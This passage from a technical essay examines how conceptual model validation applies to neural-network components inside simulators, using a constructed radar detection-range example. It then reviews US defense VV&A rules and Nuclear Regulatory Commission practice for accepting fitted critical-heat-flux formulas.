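# Conceptual model validation for simulator components learned from data

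## What conceptual model validation checks, and what a learned component lacks

In conceptual model validation, reviewers read a description of what a computer simulation represents and assumes, and judge whether those assumptions are sound enough for its intended use. In principle, they do this before anyone compares the simulation's results with measurements. In defense, this step is part of verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A), a process that US policy requires and that ends when an official decides whether the simulation is acceptable for a stated purpose.

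All of this assumes that somebody can write the description. Developers now use machine learning to fit some simulator components to data, and nobody writes down the assumptions in these learned components, mostly because nobody chooses them. A neural network that predicts how far away a radar will detect an aircraft contains no equation that a radar engineer could read and dispute. The official who has to approve the simulator therefore needs some other reason to trust it. Records of the training data might provide one, as might methods for looking inside trained networks. Nuclear regulators, aircraft certifiers, climate scientists, astronomers and weather forecasters have all faced versions of this problem.

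### The terms and the four checks

*Model Verification and Validation Methods* (Petty, 2014) defines a model as a representation of something else and a simulation as the execution of a model over time. People also commonly call the program itself a simulation.

The intended use of a simulation is the stated purpose for which people will use its results. Validity and accreditation both depend on it. Robert Sargent, a simulation researcher at Syracuse University whose scheme much of the field follows, holds that a model used to answer several questions needs a separate judgment of validity for each. His *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) considers a model valid for a set of conditions if its accuracy there falls within an acceptable range, which developers should fix before they start building or very soon after. AMSO's *Modeling & Simulation Glossary*, a US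 Army reference, defines accreditation as official certification that a model or simulation is acceptable for use "for a specific purpose".

Reviewers judge a simulation against a referent, the codified body of knowledge about what is being simulated. For a radar, the referent would include the physics of radio waves and the records of range trials.

The conceptual model stands between the referent and the code. The NATO research group MSG-058 defined it as "an implementation-independent description of the content and internal representations" of a simulation (quoted in Morse, Aros and Rowan, 2026, *Stop Chasing the Perfect Requirement Specification*). "Implementation-independent" means that the description would stay the same if programmers rewrote the software in another language. The definition also requires the logic, architecture, algorithms and available data, along with an explicit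 recognition of assumptions and limitations. *Ideas About Simulation Conceptual Model Development* (Pace, 2000) gives a shorter list: assumptions, algorithms, characteristics, relationships and data.

Sargent separates four checks:

- Conceptual model validation determines whether the theories and assumptions under the conceptual model are correct, and whether its representation of the real system is "reasonable" for the intended purpose.
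- Computerized model verification (verification for short) ensures that the program implements the conceptual model correctly.
- Operational validation, or output validation in plainer words, determines whether the simulation's results are accurate enough for the purpose over the whole domain of intended use.
- Data validity ensures that the data for building, testing and running the model are adequate and correct.

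Developers go round this loop several times, and any change to the model sends them back through verification and validation.

Reviewers validate a conceptual model partly with statistical tests and partly by reading and discussing it. If the developer assumed that customers arrive at random at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), reviewers can test that against records of arrivals. If the developer used a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one, they check whether the real system behaves that way. In face validation, experts on the real system judge whether the flowchart or equations are reasonable. In a structured walkthrough, the developer explains the model in detail to a group of peers. In tracing, reviewers follow one entity, such as a single aircraft, through each part of the model to check its logic. All of these techniques require the model's structure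 to be stated.

### Three jobs of a conceptual model

Verification requires a reference to compare the simulation with. Morse and colleagues take from a US Navy handbook a distinction between requirements verification, which compares the simulation with the list of capabilities the customer asked for, and design verification, which compares it with the documented conceptual model. If a programmer types a cube root where the design has a fourth root, requirements verification may miss the error, because the requirement was to "predict detection range" and the program still does so. Design verification catches it immediately. With a learned component, programmers can still check that the training code and the arithmetic run as designed, but they have no intended relation between inputs and outputs to compare the result with.

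The conceptual model also gives a reason to trust a simulation under untested conditions. Pace calls it "the only rational basis" for judging what a simulation can do outside its tests. Output validation alone is not enough because, as Sargent points out, passing tests under many conditions doesn't guarantee that a model is valid throughout its domain, and testing the whole domain usually costs too much. The problem is often worse in defense, where the weapon or war being simulated may not exist yet. Sargent thinks very high confidence in a model is usually impossible when nobody can collect data on the real system.

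Pace argues briefly that judgments about untested cases have to rest on the conceptual model because it turns requirements into specifications. An example gives the claim further support. If an engineer knows that detection range depends on how radio waves spread out, and that they spread in the same way whatever they strike, then a successful test on a large aircraft is some evidence about a small one. Without that assumption, the test is evidence only about large aircraft. Still, it is a strong claim that only the conceptual model can support such judgments, and anyone who proposes a substitute for the model is in effect disputing it.

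Finally, the accrediting official and later users learn from the conceptual model what the developers assumed and left out. As Morse and colleagues put it, an analyst who does not know a simulation's limitations takes on an unknown amount of risk. Such an analyst may do better with a less powerful simulation whose simplifications they know and can design a study around. The same information matters when someone joins two simulations. Pace warns that algorithms from different sources may rest on contradictory assumptions, such as different models of the shape of the Earth.

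Some of the benefit comes from writing the description and agreeing on it. In *Iterative and Incremental Validation of Simulation Conceptual Models*, Çilden, Sezer and colleagues (2023) observe that sponsors, users and developers all bring tacit assumptions, which become explicit only gradually as people negotiate over the model. In their example, someone asks for a radar model to respond to the atmosphere, and the project turns out to need an expert in environmental modeling as well as experts in radar, the users' aims and computing. A team can train a network on radar data without ever having that conversation.

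### A constructed radar example

The numbers that follow are constructed and describe no real radar. A radar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. The power of the pulse falls with the square of the distance on the way out and again with the square of the distance on the way back, so the strength of the echo is proportional to σ/R⁴, where R is the distance to the target and σ is its radar cross-section in square meters, a measure of how large it looks to the radar. The radar detects the target when the echo exceeds a fixed threshold. Setting the echo equal to the threshold and solving for R makes the detection range proportional to the fourth root of σ. Let the constants work out so that

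R = 100·σ^(1/4) km.

Now take a developer who does not use this physics. The developer has good trial data for targets between 1 and 10 square meters, and fits a curve to them:

R = 100 + 77.8·log10(σ) km.

| Cross-section σ (m²) | Range by the law (km) | Range by the fitted curve (km) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 178 | 178 | 0% |
| 5 | 150 | 154 | +3% |
| 3 | 132 | 137 | +4% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
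| 0.5 | 84 | 77 | −9% |
| 0.1 | 56 | 22 | −61% |
| 0.05 | 47 | −1 | impossible |

Suppose the intended use requires accuracy within 5% and the real radar follows the law. Both formulas then pass output validation between 1 and 10 square meters, because the gap between them peaks at about 4.2%, near 2.8 square meters. Even perfect measurements there would leave the fitted curve within tolerance, so running more trials of the same kind would not change the result. Holding back part of the trial data for testing, which is standard practice, would not change it either, because the held-back trials come from the same range.

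A reviewer who looks at the assumed form can tell the law from the fitted curve in a minute. The range doubles under the law when the cross-section grows sixteenfold. The fitted curve instead adds 77.8 km for every tenfold increase and subtracts 77.8 km for every tenfold decrease, from any starting point and for no obvious physical reason. Its range falls to zero just above 0.05 square meters and is negative for smaller targets. The reviewer could also find this without reading the formula, by using what Sargent calls an extreme condition test, which here means shrinking the target toward nothing and checking whether the range shrinks toward nothing too. That test needs no trial data on tiny targets, but it does need somebody who knows what must happen to the range for them, so it checks the assumed form through the outputs.

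The fourth-root law also makes assumptions, including a clear line of sight, no jamming and a constant threshold. These may well fail on a real battlefield, but they are written down, so a radar engineer can object to each one.

The fitted curve is still valid by Sargent's definition for a study in which every target lies between 1 and 10 square meters, and an official could reasonably accredit it for that study. Çilden and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that it is not meaningful to discuss operational validity without an agreed conceptual model. But without one, nobody can say which other targets the curve works for. If a colleague puts a small drone of 0.1 square meters into the accredited simulator, the program returns 22 km where the law gives 56 km, and no error message appears.

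Sargent's list of validation methods includes a position he calls positive economics, which treats output validation as sufficient: a model's outcomes must be correct, but its assumptions and causal structure don't matter. That seems fair for a component that will only ever run under conditions like those of its tests, provided the tests measure the right outcomes. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, report a case from simulations that use language models to represent people. The simulated population's average response to a scenario was valid, but individual agents flipped between opposite decisions every other day so that the average held. Such a simulation would pass a test of averages but give nonsensical results to a user studying how one person changes their mind.

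### What a learned component has instead

The form of the fitted curve in the radar example is easy to check because the curve is a single line of algebra, and a reviewer can see the logarithm in it. If the developer had trained a neural network on the same trials, the same behavior would be spread over thousands of parameters.

Components of this kind already run inside simulators. Feldkamp and colleagues describe a factory simulation by Bergmann and others in which an algorithm sets the order in which items leave a sorting buffer. The modelers trained the algorithm on the real factory's logs instead of writing the priority rules themselves, and it makes each decision as the simulation runs. Feldkamp and colleagues also describe networks that Woerrlein and Strassburger trained to turn the code for a machine tool's jobs into power consumption curves, for use inside a production line model.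 Learned components are attractive because writing out such relations by hand is slow, and sometimes nobody knows them.

Sargent's scheme was not designed for learned components. In *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, Sargent (2015) states that a simulation model is a structural model, one that contains the logical and causal relationships of the real system, and contrasts it with empirical models developed purely from data, such as regressions. A learned component is an empirical model inside a structural one. It still comes with several things a reviewer can inspect, and each settles some assumptions.

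The inputs determine what the component can respond to. A network that receives only the cross-section cannot respond to rain, so its developer has assumed, knowingly or not, that rain does not matter or that it will always be about as rainy as it was during the trials. A reviewer can identify this assumption from the list of inputs, but the list does not show how the output depends on each input or whether an input is acting as a proxy for another variable. If all the small targets in the trials also flew low, the network's output could depend on size when the real cause was altitude.

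The architecture, meaning the arrangement of the network's units and connections, determines which functions training can produce. A developer can make this set very narrow. For example, a network that takes the logarithm of the cross-section, returns the logarithm of the range, and has only one straight-line step in between can only produce laws of the form R = a·σ^b. Training then sets a and b, and a radar engineer can check whether b is near one quarter. Most architectures are much less restrictive and let the data determine nearly everything about the relation, but they can still impose a form where there are no data. A common type of network consists of units that each output either zero or a straight-line function of their input. If such a network takes log σ and returns the range in kilometers, its output beyond the last bend is a straight line in log σ, which is the form of the bad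 curve above and not something a developer would state as a belief about radar.

The developer decides what counts as an error by choosing the training objective, the score that training is meant to improve. Squared error in kilometers penalizes a 4% miss at 178 km more than a 4% miss at 100 km, so using it assumes that the first mistake matters more. An objective can also include a penalty for breaking a known law. Without one, the network's behavior where there are no data does not affect the score, and the objective does not determine which of many equally good functions training will produce. Those functions may differ widely under new conditions. This is called underspecification.

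The training data determine more about a learned component than anything else does, and they are the hardest part to interpret. They determine which conditions the component was trained on, and they contain every regularity that happened to hold during collection, such as those due to the season, the operators' habits or the one type of aircraft available that month. If the component relies on such a regularity and nobody has recorded it, the regularity is an implicit assumption. In an ordinary simulation project, modelers specify the relations and use data to help form theories, set parameters and test assumptions. In a learned component, the relations also come from the data. Sargent remarks that people often leave data validity out of model validation, and that not much can be done to determine whether data are correct. Both problems are more worrying when the data also supply the relations.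 According to Feldkamp and colleagues, results can worsen quickly as one moves away from the training data without further guidance such as a causal framework.

That leaves the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Together with the architecture, they determine the network's output for every input. Anyone can give the network a target of 0.1 square meters and read off its answer. But a list of weights contains no explanation of that answer and no indication of which answers depend on the same assumption, so an expert reading the list has nothing to disagree with.

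Conventional simulators often fall short of the ideal too. Valle and McGregor (2004), writing in *The DMT Master Conceptual Model* about the defense simulations they knew, said that every simulation has a conceptual model but developers rarely document it formally. However, the programmers of a conventional simulator had something in mind when they wrote the code, and a patient reader can recover much of it. Feldkamp and colleagues mention work that uses AI to rebuild a conceptual model from code in order to check the implementation. A network's weights are learned from data and may not reflect any idea that a person had in mind.

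Developers sometimes train a network to imitate an existing simulation that runs too slowly, and use the network in its place. This avoids much of the difficulty of validating a learned component if the slow simulation has a validated conceptual model, because reviewers know what the network is supposed to compute and can run the original wherever they want another point of comparison. When a network is trained on field data, reviewers have no such model to consult and no original simulation to run.

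### Candidate substitutes

Five things might partly replace the missing check. The first is a controlled development process, in which developers restrict in advance what the component can compute and follow a fixed procedure for fitting and testing it, so that reviewers can judge the procedure. The second is data documentation, which records where the training data came from, what conditions they cover and how people processed them. In the radar case, it would have shown that no target was smaller than 1 square meter. The third is interpretability, which covers methods for finding out what a trained network computes and which inputs it relies on. Complete success with the radar network would mean finding the logarithm. The fourth is testing the component's behavior against known facts, in situations where theory gives the answer even though nobody has measured it, such as a target that shrinks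 to nothing. The fifth is expert judgment, in which people who know the real system judge whether the component's behavior is believable. This is face validation applied to outputs instead of equations.

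## The United States defense rules and how they are followed

Suppose the developer of the radar component trains a neural network on the same trials, puts it into a simulator, and wants the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) to rely on the results. A general instruction on simulations and a military standard for the paperwork both apply to this network. If the results will stand in for live tests of a weapon, a stricter manual applies as well. The instruction never mentions machine learning, and only a few clauses in the manual come close to addressing it. The department wrote its other rules for artificial intelligence mainly for AI inside weapons, not for AI inside the simulators that help test them.

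### What a program must file

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) covers all models, simulations and associated data that support the department's decisions. Programs must verify and validate them throughout their life cycles, and an accreditation authority must approve them for a specific intended use. Some subjects have their own final validation authority, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency for foreign forces. The instruction defines a model as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, entity, phenomenon or process. A neural network that predicts detection range fits that definition, so the same requirements apply to it.

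The difficulty starts with verification, which the instruction defines as determining that a model and its data accurately represent "the developer's conceptual description and specifications". It does not define a conceptual description or set how detailed one must be. For the fourth-root law, the description would contain the law itself, and a reviewer could compare the code with it. The developer of a network could describe the physics they believe in, which a reviewer could check, but the network was not trained to follow that physics and may not do so. Or the developer could describe the training, stating that a network of a certain size was fitted to certain trials and predicts range to within 5%. The network will match this second description because the description omits how range depends on cross-section, so verification would succeed without anyone having examined an assumption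 about radar.

The instruction also sets a minimum record for every program. Suppose the network has learned the same relation as the fitted curve in the previous section. Its developer could fill in most of the record without trouble:

| Item in the minimum record | Possible entry for the radar network |
|---|---|
| Version | Identifiers for the file of weights and the training code |
| Intended use | Detection range in a study of aircraft between 1 and 10 m² |
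| Requirements and acceptability criteria | Predicted range within 5% of measured range |
| Activities and results | Comparison with trials kept out of training; largest error about 4% |
| Data sources, dates and metadata | Trial records by date, site, aircraft and weather |
| Limitations and risks | No targets below 1 m²; no jamming |
| Assumptions | Weather and altitude do not matter, or stay as they were in the trials |

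The last row omits the most important assumption, the form of the relation between cross-section and range, yet the record looks complete.

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-3022* (2008) provides templates for an accreditation plan, a verification and validation (V&V) plan, a V&V report and an accreditation report. Different groups usually write these documents at different times, and the templates help them share the information that all four need. That saves work, but a sparse list of assumptions in the first plan could easily end up in all four documents. Instruction 5000.61 recommends using the templates as far as practicable. It also lets programs tailor the whole process and balance it against the importance and risk of the simulation's use, so an official can accept a sparse entry when little depends on the simulation.

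### Stricter rules for operational and live fire tests

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) applies when simulation results replace live data that an operational or live fire test would otherwise need. Operational tests check whether a system works for its users under realistic conditions, and live fire tests check how well it survives attack and how lethal it is. The manual therefore does not cover a learned component in a simulator used only for training or wargames, though the instruction and the individual service's rules still apply.

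V&V plans under the manual must follow the MIL-STD-3022 outline. The manual never uses the term "conceptual model", but several of its clauses cover the same assumptions. A plan must give the simulation's assumptions, limitations and uncertainty, and the root cause of that uncertainty. It must also describe any condition that the tests will not vary, and any missing parameter, that could significantly influence the results. The radar developer can meet this last requirement from the network's list of inputs, which lacks altitude and rainfall. Describing the missing parameters recovers a useful part of a conceptual model, but it does not reveal the radar network's error, which lies in how the network uses one of the inputs it has.

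The manual's requirements for uncertainty are harder to meet. V&V reports must quantify both statistical error, which shrinks as samples accumulate, and systematic error, which does not, even where the simulation cannot be compared with live data. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) describes a method by Roy and Oberkampf for doing this. An analyst runs the simulation many times with varied inputs and draws a band around the resulting distributions. The analyst then measures how far the simulation disagrees with experiments and widens the band on both sides by that amount to allow for error in the form of the model.

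Between 1 and 10 square meters, the radar network's error is always less than 6 km. At 0.1 square meters it predicts 22 km, so a band extending 6 km either side would run from 16 to 28 km, whereas the fourth-root law gives 56 km. The developer would have met the requirement with a badly wrong number, because the error in the tested region is a poor guide to the error in a region where the form of the relation fails.

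The developer could learn more about the root cause by training several networks on the same trials from different random starting points and comparing their predictions for small targets. If the predictions differed, that would show that the data do not determine the answer for small targets. The developer could conclude less from similar predictions, since networks of the same type may all continue in the same straight line beyond the data.

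The clause that applies most directly to learned components forbids programs from validating a simulation with the data they used to create, fit or train it. Developers can easily comply by setting some trials aside. But the clause allows other data from the same conditions, so a random tenth of the radar trials would qualify, and the fitted curve passes a test against those trials.

This clause also fits awkwardly with another part of the manual, which requires programs to predict, test live and then refine the simulation with the new data. Once a program has used a trial's data for retraining, it needs new trials to validate the retrained model. Adjusting the constant in the fourth-root law leaves the rest of the law unchanged, and reviewers can see that, whereas retraining a network may change its output for any input. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial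 Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that testers generally cannot predict how, or by how much, retraining will change performance. The manual allows for several rounds of VV&A but does not specify how much of it a program must repeat after retraining.

When live data are scarce, a program may break a simulation into parts and validate each part and all the connections, sometimes with laboratory tests that would not suit the whole. This works well when a learned network is treated as one part. Reviewers can compare the network alone with measurements, and they can check whether the rest of the simulator ever passes it a target outside the range of its training. That check would have caught the small drone in the previous section. The method does not work inside the network, because the network's units do not correspond to an antenna, the atmosphere and a receiver.

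The developer can avoid this problem by making the learned part smaller. For example, the network could predict only an aircraft's radar cross-section from its shape and the angle of view, and an ordinary formula could turn the cross-section into a range. An engineer could then read the fourth-root law in the code, and a laboratory could measure cross-sections directly to check the network's predictions.

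Finally, under the manual, programs should keep extrapolation to a minimum, but in some cases they may extrapolate from physical law "or other well-established sources of knowledge", provided they understand the limitations and quantify the uncertainty. The fourth-root law qualifies, but an ordinary network doesn't, however closely it follows the law in the tested range, because it may depart from the law outside that range. The developer could instead use the narrow architecture from the previous section, which can only produce power laws, and defend the fitted exponent on physical grounds. Programs can't use this clause if no established law or similar knowledge exists for the thing being simulated.

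Reviewers could also compare an ordinary network with the law at untested sizes. The modeling and simulation guidebook includes a scoring scheme by Stafford and colleagues that would give such a comparison little weight. The scheme ranks referents from 1 to 9, with expert judgment at the bottom, predictions from physics just above it and real-world operational data at the top. No model can score higher than its best referent. This ranking makes sense for a complicated system whose physics is uncertain, but it seems too harsh for the radar network, because a well-understood law is a better guide to a small drone than any number of trials with large aircraft. The scheme scores coverage of the intended conditions separately, though, so trials with large aircraft would lose points for not covering small drones.

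Where no live data exist, Manual 5000.102 suggests sensitivity analysis, comparison with a more detailed model, or expert review. It also warns that the lack of live data may prevent accreditation for those conditions, which is probably the right outcome for the radar network below 1 square meter. The manual mentions emulators and metamodels (statistical models that imitate a simulation) only as tools for exploring the simulation's results. It has no procedure for a fitted model that is itself part of the simulation.

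### The conceptual model as the seventh step

The department published its modeling and simulation guidebook in May 2025 as nonbinding recommendations. The guidebook takes a sequence of nine steps from a handbook by Wojton and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses. In the first five, the program defines the intended use, the outputs to measure, the factors that may affect them, the acceptability criteria and the amount of data needed. In the sixth, it alternates between modeling and testing until the simulation is accurate enough. In the seventh, it verifies that the final version represents "the intended conceptual model". It then compares the simulation with real-world data and decides whether the simulation is acceptable.

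None of the nine steps tests whether the conceptual model is sound, which Sargent treats as a separate check. The steps use the conceptual model only as a standard for the code. A learned component could easily get through the first six steps, since training roughly consists of adjusting a model until its outputs match the data. At the seventh, reviewers would have no conceptual model to compare it with. Making this comparison so late is risky for conventional simulators too, because after many rounds of adjustment a developer may be tempted to write the conceptual model to match the code.

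Defense testers have emphasized outputs for some time. The Department of Defense's *MandS for TandE Guidance 3.0* called for rigorous comparison of live and simulated data, supported by documentation review and expert evaluation. The guidance rests on memoranda from 2016 and 2017 that Manual 5000.102 has since canceled.

The 2025 guidebook gives advice on fitted models in its discussion of metamodels, which are statistical models fitted to a simulation's outputs. It advises analysts to hold back some outputs and check whether the metamodel predicts them as well as it predicts the outputs used to fit it. This advice suits a network that imitates a slow simulation better than one that learned from field trials.

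One of the guidebook's examples shows how readily testers accept a formula fitted to trials. It uses invented data from 22 test runs of a missile warning system, which must detect a threat and hand it over to a countermeasure. The analysts fit the handover time with a constant and six terms involving altitude, range, aircraft speed and clutter, then use the formula to predict untested cases within the region the runs covered. An engineer can see from the formula that handover takes longer at greater range and altitude, and can ask whether that makes sense. A neural network fitted to plentiful data might predict cases in the same region just as well, but the engineer would have to find out by experiment what it had learned.

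### What the rules for AI in weapons add

The Department of Defense requires far more information about training data when the AI is in the system under test. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), issued on the same day as Manual 5000.102, covers operational and live fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and for now excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI.

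Under this manual, a program's test strategy must include data cards, which describe a dataset's origin, collection and processing, and model cards, which describe a trained model's purpose and performance. Program managers must give testers access to the training data, and testers help write contracts that also give them access to the network's architecture and trained parameters. Test plans must explain how the training data relate to the test data, including how well they cover expected operating conditions.

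Testers must also keep an independent test set that developers never see. It must represent real operations and contain examples unlike the training data. For a radar that will face drones, the set ought to include small targets, and the radar network would fail on them. This requirement is a much stronger protection than Manual 5000.102's rule against reusing training data.

It is less clear whether any of this applies to a network inside a simulator. The glossary of Manual 5000.101 defines an AI-enabled system as any software, tool or other system that operates even partly by using AI. A simulator with a learned component fits this definition, so a program that acquired the simulator as a product in its own right might have to comply. But for simulations that support a test, the manual refers programs back to Instruction 5000.61 and Manual 5000.102. For example, a missile might carry a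 network that recognizes aircraft, and a simulator might use another network to predict the range of the missile's radar. The program must write a data card for the recognition network, but for the range network it need only list the data sources and metadata that Instruction 5000.61 requires. An error in the range network could still affect the verdict on the whole missile.

The February 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems narrows this gap somewhat, because it interprets Instruction 5000.61 as requiring VV&A of machine-learning models and of the data that developers use to build and test them. The guidebook is written for government teams that test AI in systems. It discusses simulation mostly as a way to test that AI, and it warns that "model" has different meanings in machine learning and simulation. But if the instruction covers an image classifier, which hardly represents a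 system or process in the way a simulation does, it must also cover a network that represents a radar.

The guidebook says that verifying such a model establishes "that learning has been achieved", meaning that the model performs its task reasonably well on data not used in training. The radar network would pass this test. Validation adds that this performance is good enough for the intended operations. Both checks now test outputs, and neither uses the developer's conceptual description. This may be the only definition of verification that most networks could meet, but it removes the reason for making verification a separate check.

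The guidebook sets a higher standard for data. Testers should determine whether the data are correct, sufficient, and free of deliberate tampering and unwanted bias. They should also check whether the data cover the whole intended mission, represent it statistically, and include labels for every feature that matters. A review of coverage would immediately show that the radar trials lacked small targets. If the trial records included altitude, the review might also show that the smaller aircraft had all flown low. These checks identify where the network lacks supporting data, but not what it will predict there.

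Two techniques in the guidebook could give reviewers something closer to a conceptual description. One is metamorphic testing, in which a tester does not know the right output but knows how it should change when an input changes. For example, a radar's range should double when the target's cross-section increases sixteenfold. When the cross-section goes from 0.1 to 1.6 square meters, however, the radar network's predicted range rises more than fivefold, from 22 to 116 km, so reviewers can see that something is wrong without a trial with a small target.

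The other technique is formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program has a stated property for every permitted input. The guidebook reports that a tool called Neurify verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 artificial neurons. That network is much smaller than a large language model, but its size may be large enough for many simulator components. The radar developer could therefore require that the range never be negative and never fall as the target grows, and try to prove both properties. The network would fail the first requirement because it gives negative ranges for very small targets.

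A list of such properties is a partial conceptual description. A radar engineer could dispute it before training, and reviewers could verify the network against it afterwards. That check would be closer to the instruction's definition of verification than a test of whether learning has occurred. The rules neither forbid nor specifically require a program to file such a list for a learned component. The developer still needs to know enough about radar to write the list, and a network with every listed property could still be wrong in some other way.

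Plans for the AI guidebook include more detail on VV&A of data and models as the department expands its policies. The modeling and simulation guidebook lists detailed verification methods and Gaussian process models, a type of statistical model, among the topics for future updates, but not neural networks inside simulators.

### How programs treat conventional simulators

The rules would set a high standard for learned components if programs followed them for conventional ones. According to Morse and colleagues, US military simulation programs rarely document their conceptual models, even though verification, validation and accreditation depend on that documentation. They call a simulation without it a "black box", a term more often applied to neural networks. All three authors work at the Naval Postgraduate School and two are military officers, so their account deserves some weight. But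 they cite a 2011 chapter by Pace for the claim that documentation is rare and did no new survey, so their evidence doesn't support a percentage.

Morse and colleagues give several reasons for the missing documents. The officials who set a simulation's requirements have usually handed them over before anyone develops a conceptual model, and acquisition staff then treat the documentation as a low-priority extra. Vendors worry about their intellectual property, and some do not want to reveal what their simulations cannot do. Developers complain that they lack guidance on writing a conceptual model. The department tried to develop one comprehensive method in the 1990s but gave up because simulations covered too many different subjects.

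Officials can still accredit a simulation that has gaps in its record. *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?* (Hall and Turner, 2025) describes how a Navy office for aircraft programs does this. Reviewers rate the evidence on ten characteristics, including conceptual model validation, and assess how much risk the gaps create for the intended use. In a hypothetical example, a simulator trains people to operate a surface-to-air missile. If its model overstates the missile's performance, operators may learn to fire at targets that are out of reach. The program needs a great deal of evidence if an error could kill someone, and less if trainees are likely to discover the error as their training continues.

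This approach gives reviewers an honest way to consider a learned component for accreditation, because they can record that the conceptual model is missing and decide whether that is acceptable for the intended use. The gap would be wide, since at least four of the ten characteristics call for documented or correct algorithms, design or assumptions. Hall and Turner also argue that accurate software, data and outputs are not enough to make a simulation credible. To assess the risk, reviewers have to estimate how likely the component is to be wrong under new conditions, which is something they would have used a conceptual model to judge.

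### Whether a network is worse than undocumented code

Learned components are arguably no worse than what the department already accepts. If officials accredit undocumented simulators because the outputs look right and experts approve, it seems inconsistent to refuse a network with the same evidence. A reviewer can't read the assumptions in a finished program either if the vendor will not share the design. Conventional simulators also contain tables of measurements and constants that somebody adjusted until the results looked right, and the code may not show where those numbers stop being valid. A network could even come with better evidence if its developer voluntarily followed Manual 5000.101 and handed over the training data, architecture and weights.

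But a conventional simulator normally lacks only a document describing its conceptual model. Morse and colleagues point out that the model can exist solely in a modeler's mind. The department can then pay the modeler to write it down or, failing that, pay engineers to read the code. With the radar network, there is no such idea to recover, and an engineer could read a very detailed account of its training and still not know what relation it had learned.

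This advantage of conventional code matters only if somebody can use it. Reading a large simulator is slow, the original programmers may have left, and an office that declined to pay for documentation at the start may not pay for it later. When the government has neither the source code nor access to the people who wrote it, an old simulator is about as opaque to the accrediting official as a network. In other cases the conventional simulator is in a better position, because the missing documentation can still be produced. Either way, the existing norm is a poor standard of comparison. Morse and colleagues describe the missing documents as a serious obstacle to complying with the department's own rules, and do not suggest that officials have found the simulators safe to use without them.

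They propose moving the review earlier. The official who owns the requirements would examine the conceptual model, send it back for changes if necessary, and validate it before the program passes to the acquisition manager and development begins. They see an opportunity for this because the department recently replaced its requirements process and gave the services more freedom to design their own. For a learned component, the review would come before training, when there is no learned relation to examine. The official could still question the choice of inputs, the architecture, the coverage of the planned data and the list of properties that the outputs must have. The official could also ask whether the learned part needs to be so large, which is much easier to raise before anyone has collected the data.

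## How nuclear regulators accept formulas fitted to data

Since it began work in 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has reviewed simulator components fitted to data. These components predict critical heat flux, the rate of heating at which boiling water stops cooling a fuel rod well. Nobody can derive it from theory accurately enough for a safety analysis, so engineers fit formulas to experiments and put them inside simulators that otherwise solve physical equations. An NRC reviewer therefore has much the same problem as a defense official reviewing a learned radar component, except that the formulas are usually short enough to read.

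### Why the formulas come from experiments

In a pressurized-water reactor, bubbles form on the metal cladding of a fuel rod and break away, and cooler water takes their place, which removes heat very quickly. If the rod gives off too much heat, vapor keeps the liquid away from the surface, probably because the bubbles crowd together. Vapor is a poor coolant, so the cladding heats up rapidly and may weaken or melt. In a boiling-water reactor, the usual danger is that a thin film of water on the rod dries out. The temperature then tends to rise less sharply, but a rod that stays dry for long enough will still fail.

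Engineers first measured critical heat flux in 1949 and ran many more experiments in the 1960s and 1970s. *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2024) states that models based on the physical mechanisms can predict it to some extent, but that reactor design still requires formulas fitted to tests of the particular design. The best-known general tool is the "2006 lookup table", which Groeneveld and others published in 2007. It gives the critical heat flux in a tube 8 mm wide for a given pressure, mass flux (the mass of water flowing through each square meter per second) and quality (roughly, the share of the flow that is steam). Engineers apply correction factors for other shapes and sizes.

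In a safety analysis, the simulator calculates the flow conditions at many points in the reactor, and the formula uses them to predict the critical heat flux at each point. The simulator then divides this prediction by the actual heat flux there. A ratio above 1 means the rod still has some margin.

### The NRC's generic safety case

*Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* (Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues, 2019) turns some 40 years of NRC reviews into a generic safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe for a given use. In the document, "critical boiling transition" means the failure of cooling in either type of reactor. The NRC issued it as a draft for comment. It records what staff have usually accepted and does not create new rules.

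The argument starts from the claim that the model can be trusted and divides it into smaller goals, each necessary and all together sufficient. The division continues until evidence can settle each goal directly, which results in 34 such goals. For each of these, Kaizer and colleagues rank the possible evidence from weakest to strongest and report which level NRC staff have usually accepted. Their introductory example divides the claim that a bridge is safe to drive over into "the bridge can hold my car" and "no natural disaster will happen while I cross". Dividing the claim this way makes it easy for a critic to see that the argument ignores the other drivers.

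The table condenses the 34 goals into the ten groups above them.

| Group of goals | What reviewers check | Evidence that NRC staff have usually accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Experimental data** | | |
| Credible test facility | Reviewers understand the facility, and its results agree with an outside source | A detailed description; comparison with data from another credible facility |
| Accurate measurements | Quality assurance, test order, method, instrument error, repeated tests, heat losses | An audited quality program; randomized blocks of tests; at least one repeated test |
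| Conditions like those in the reactor | Dimensions, spacers, heating patterns, other differences | For pressurized-water reactors, a smaller bundle with the same spacer design |
| **Model generation** | | |
| Mathematical form | The necessary inputs; the reasons for the form | Inputs that earlier models used; a justification of the form's essential elements |
| Coefficients | Which data trained the model; how the developer calculated the coefficients | A detailed description of the method |
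| **Error quantification** | | |
| The right error | Whether the error reflects how analysts will use the model | The error of the model inside the larger simulator |
| Distribution of data | Independent test data, range of use, data density, sparse regions | 20% to 30% of data held back; plots of every pair of inputs; reasons for using the model in sparse regions |
| Consistency of the error | Differences between groups of data, dangerous regions, trends | Statistics from the worst group; plots of the error against each input |
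| Size of the uncertainty | The choice of data and statistics; any extra allowance | A statistical limit whose assumptions have passed tests |
| Implementation | Same code, same method, rapidly changing conditions | For pressurized-water reactors, the same code and options in testing and use |

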